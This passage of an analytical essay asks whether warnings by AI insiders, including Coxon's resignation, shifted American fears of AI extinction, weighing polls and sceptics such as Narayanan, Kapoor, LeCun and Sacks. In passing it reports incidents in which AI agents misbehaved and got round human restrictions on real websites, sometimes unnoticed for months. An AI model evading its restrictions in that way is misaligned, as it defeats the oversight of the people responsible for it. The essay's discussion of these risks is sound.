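These polls don't establish that the warnings alarmed the public. Eleven months before Coxon resigned, 53% of Americans already thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That figure comes from the poll at the top of the table, which YouGov ran for Yahoo News. In a poll of voters in early June 2026, only 27% thought that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Different wording and samples are a much likelier explanation for the gap than a halving of belief in the danger while AI was improving rapidly. Those differences could just as easily make concern appear to rise when it hadn't.

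To tell whether events changed public opinion, you need answers to the same question from before and after them. Quinnipiac asked about harm from AI in daily life in both March and September, and the answers were no more pessimistic in September. But the question wasn't about extinction, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on how people see that risk.

Even a clear rise in September could have had several causes. The heads of AI companies and the public could both have been reacting to the same things, such as better models and news of rogue agents. Public opinion could also have influenced the executives, who had a reason to sound responsible if they saw voters turning against their industry before an election. Candidates were attacking technology companies and data centres in the same weeks. Pollsters also ask about AI when it is in the news, so there are many polls from just after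 the warnings and few from just before.

A poll already under way when Coxon resigned would be much better evidence. If a pollster had been calling random people between 4 and 12 September, those who answered on the 7th and those who answered on the 10th would have been similar on average, except that only the second group could have heard the news. With 1,000 people interviewed before the news and 1,000 after, the comparison would detect a shift of about 5 points. It still wouldn't show whether people were responding to Coxon's reasons or just to an insider quitting.

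In *Politico*'s poll, people didn't simply accept what insiders said. About half thought AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity believe their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to *The Express Tribune*. A demonstration avoids this distrust only if people can see it for themselves. Hardly anyone watched the agents misbehave, and the public heard about it from the companies, so whether people were persuaded probably depended on how much they trusted those companies.

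### Those who were not moved

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that what a system can do in a laboratory matters much less than how people use it. Businesses and governments change slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, and they normally want a system to work reliably on small tasks before they trust it with large ones. On this view, people will have time to notice failures and limit them with ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted permissions.

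Their argument has held up better than the forecasts of slow technical progress, because AI can now prove famous theorems but its effects on growth and employment are still modest. They can also point out that companies found the misbehaving agents and dealt with them, which is how people make other technologies safe. But the incidents count against one part of the argument. Companies gave the agents access to real websites before anyone had shown that the agents would respect restrictions, so at least some developers don't wait for proof of reliability. In some cases, the people affected didn't find out for months.

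LeCun's scepticism is more about the technology. He has argued for years that models trained mainly on text will not reach human-level intelligence, because they lack the understanding of the physical world that even a cat has. The advances in mathematics count against the view that such models could never reason, but they don't refute LeCun's main point, because mathematics needs no knowledge of the physical world. They do make his point less reassuring, since a system that could break into computer networks and do AI research might be dangerous even if it couldn't do simple physical tasks.

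David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacks the motives behind the warnings. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed new laws for the leading AI companies in November 2026, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies help write rules that keep smaller competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable, because rich companies can more easily afford expensive tests. But it doesn't explain why Coxon gave up his job or why Bengio, an academic, raised the alarm in 2023. It is also an objection to a particular law, and a rule can be needed even if a company profits from it.

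Trump opposes a slowdown for a different reason, which is that China might gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Someone could hold that view and still think that AI might kill everyone, so further incidents may do little to change it. Evidence that China would also agree to slow down might do more.

Other sceptics think the insiders' warnings come from a shared outlook. Kohout (2026), who has spent years building and researching AI, traces them in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* to beliefs that are common in the technology industry. The warnings could still be right, but if a thousand people joined a few companies partly because they already thought AI might be the most important and dangerous invention in history, their agreement is weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions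 would be.

People can accept every detail of an incident and still disagree about what it implies. WPS News' *AI Threats This Week* (2026) concedes that agents can get round human restrictions but says that the larger claim about extinction remains unproven. That is correct, and it would be correct after almost any incident that people survived. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation compares the arrival of ChatGPT to the sea suddenly drawing back from a beach, which people treat as a curiosity unless they know enough about tsunamis to run.

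Bengio makes a related point with a story about two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction had perhaps a 10% chance of working, and that the conservative thing was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. They had the same evidence and might even have agreed on the 10% estimate.
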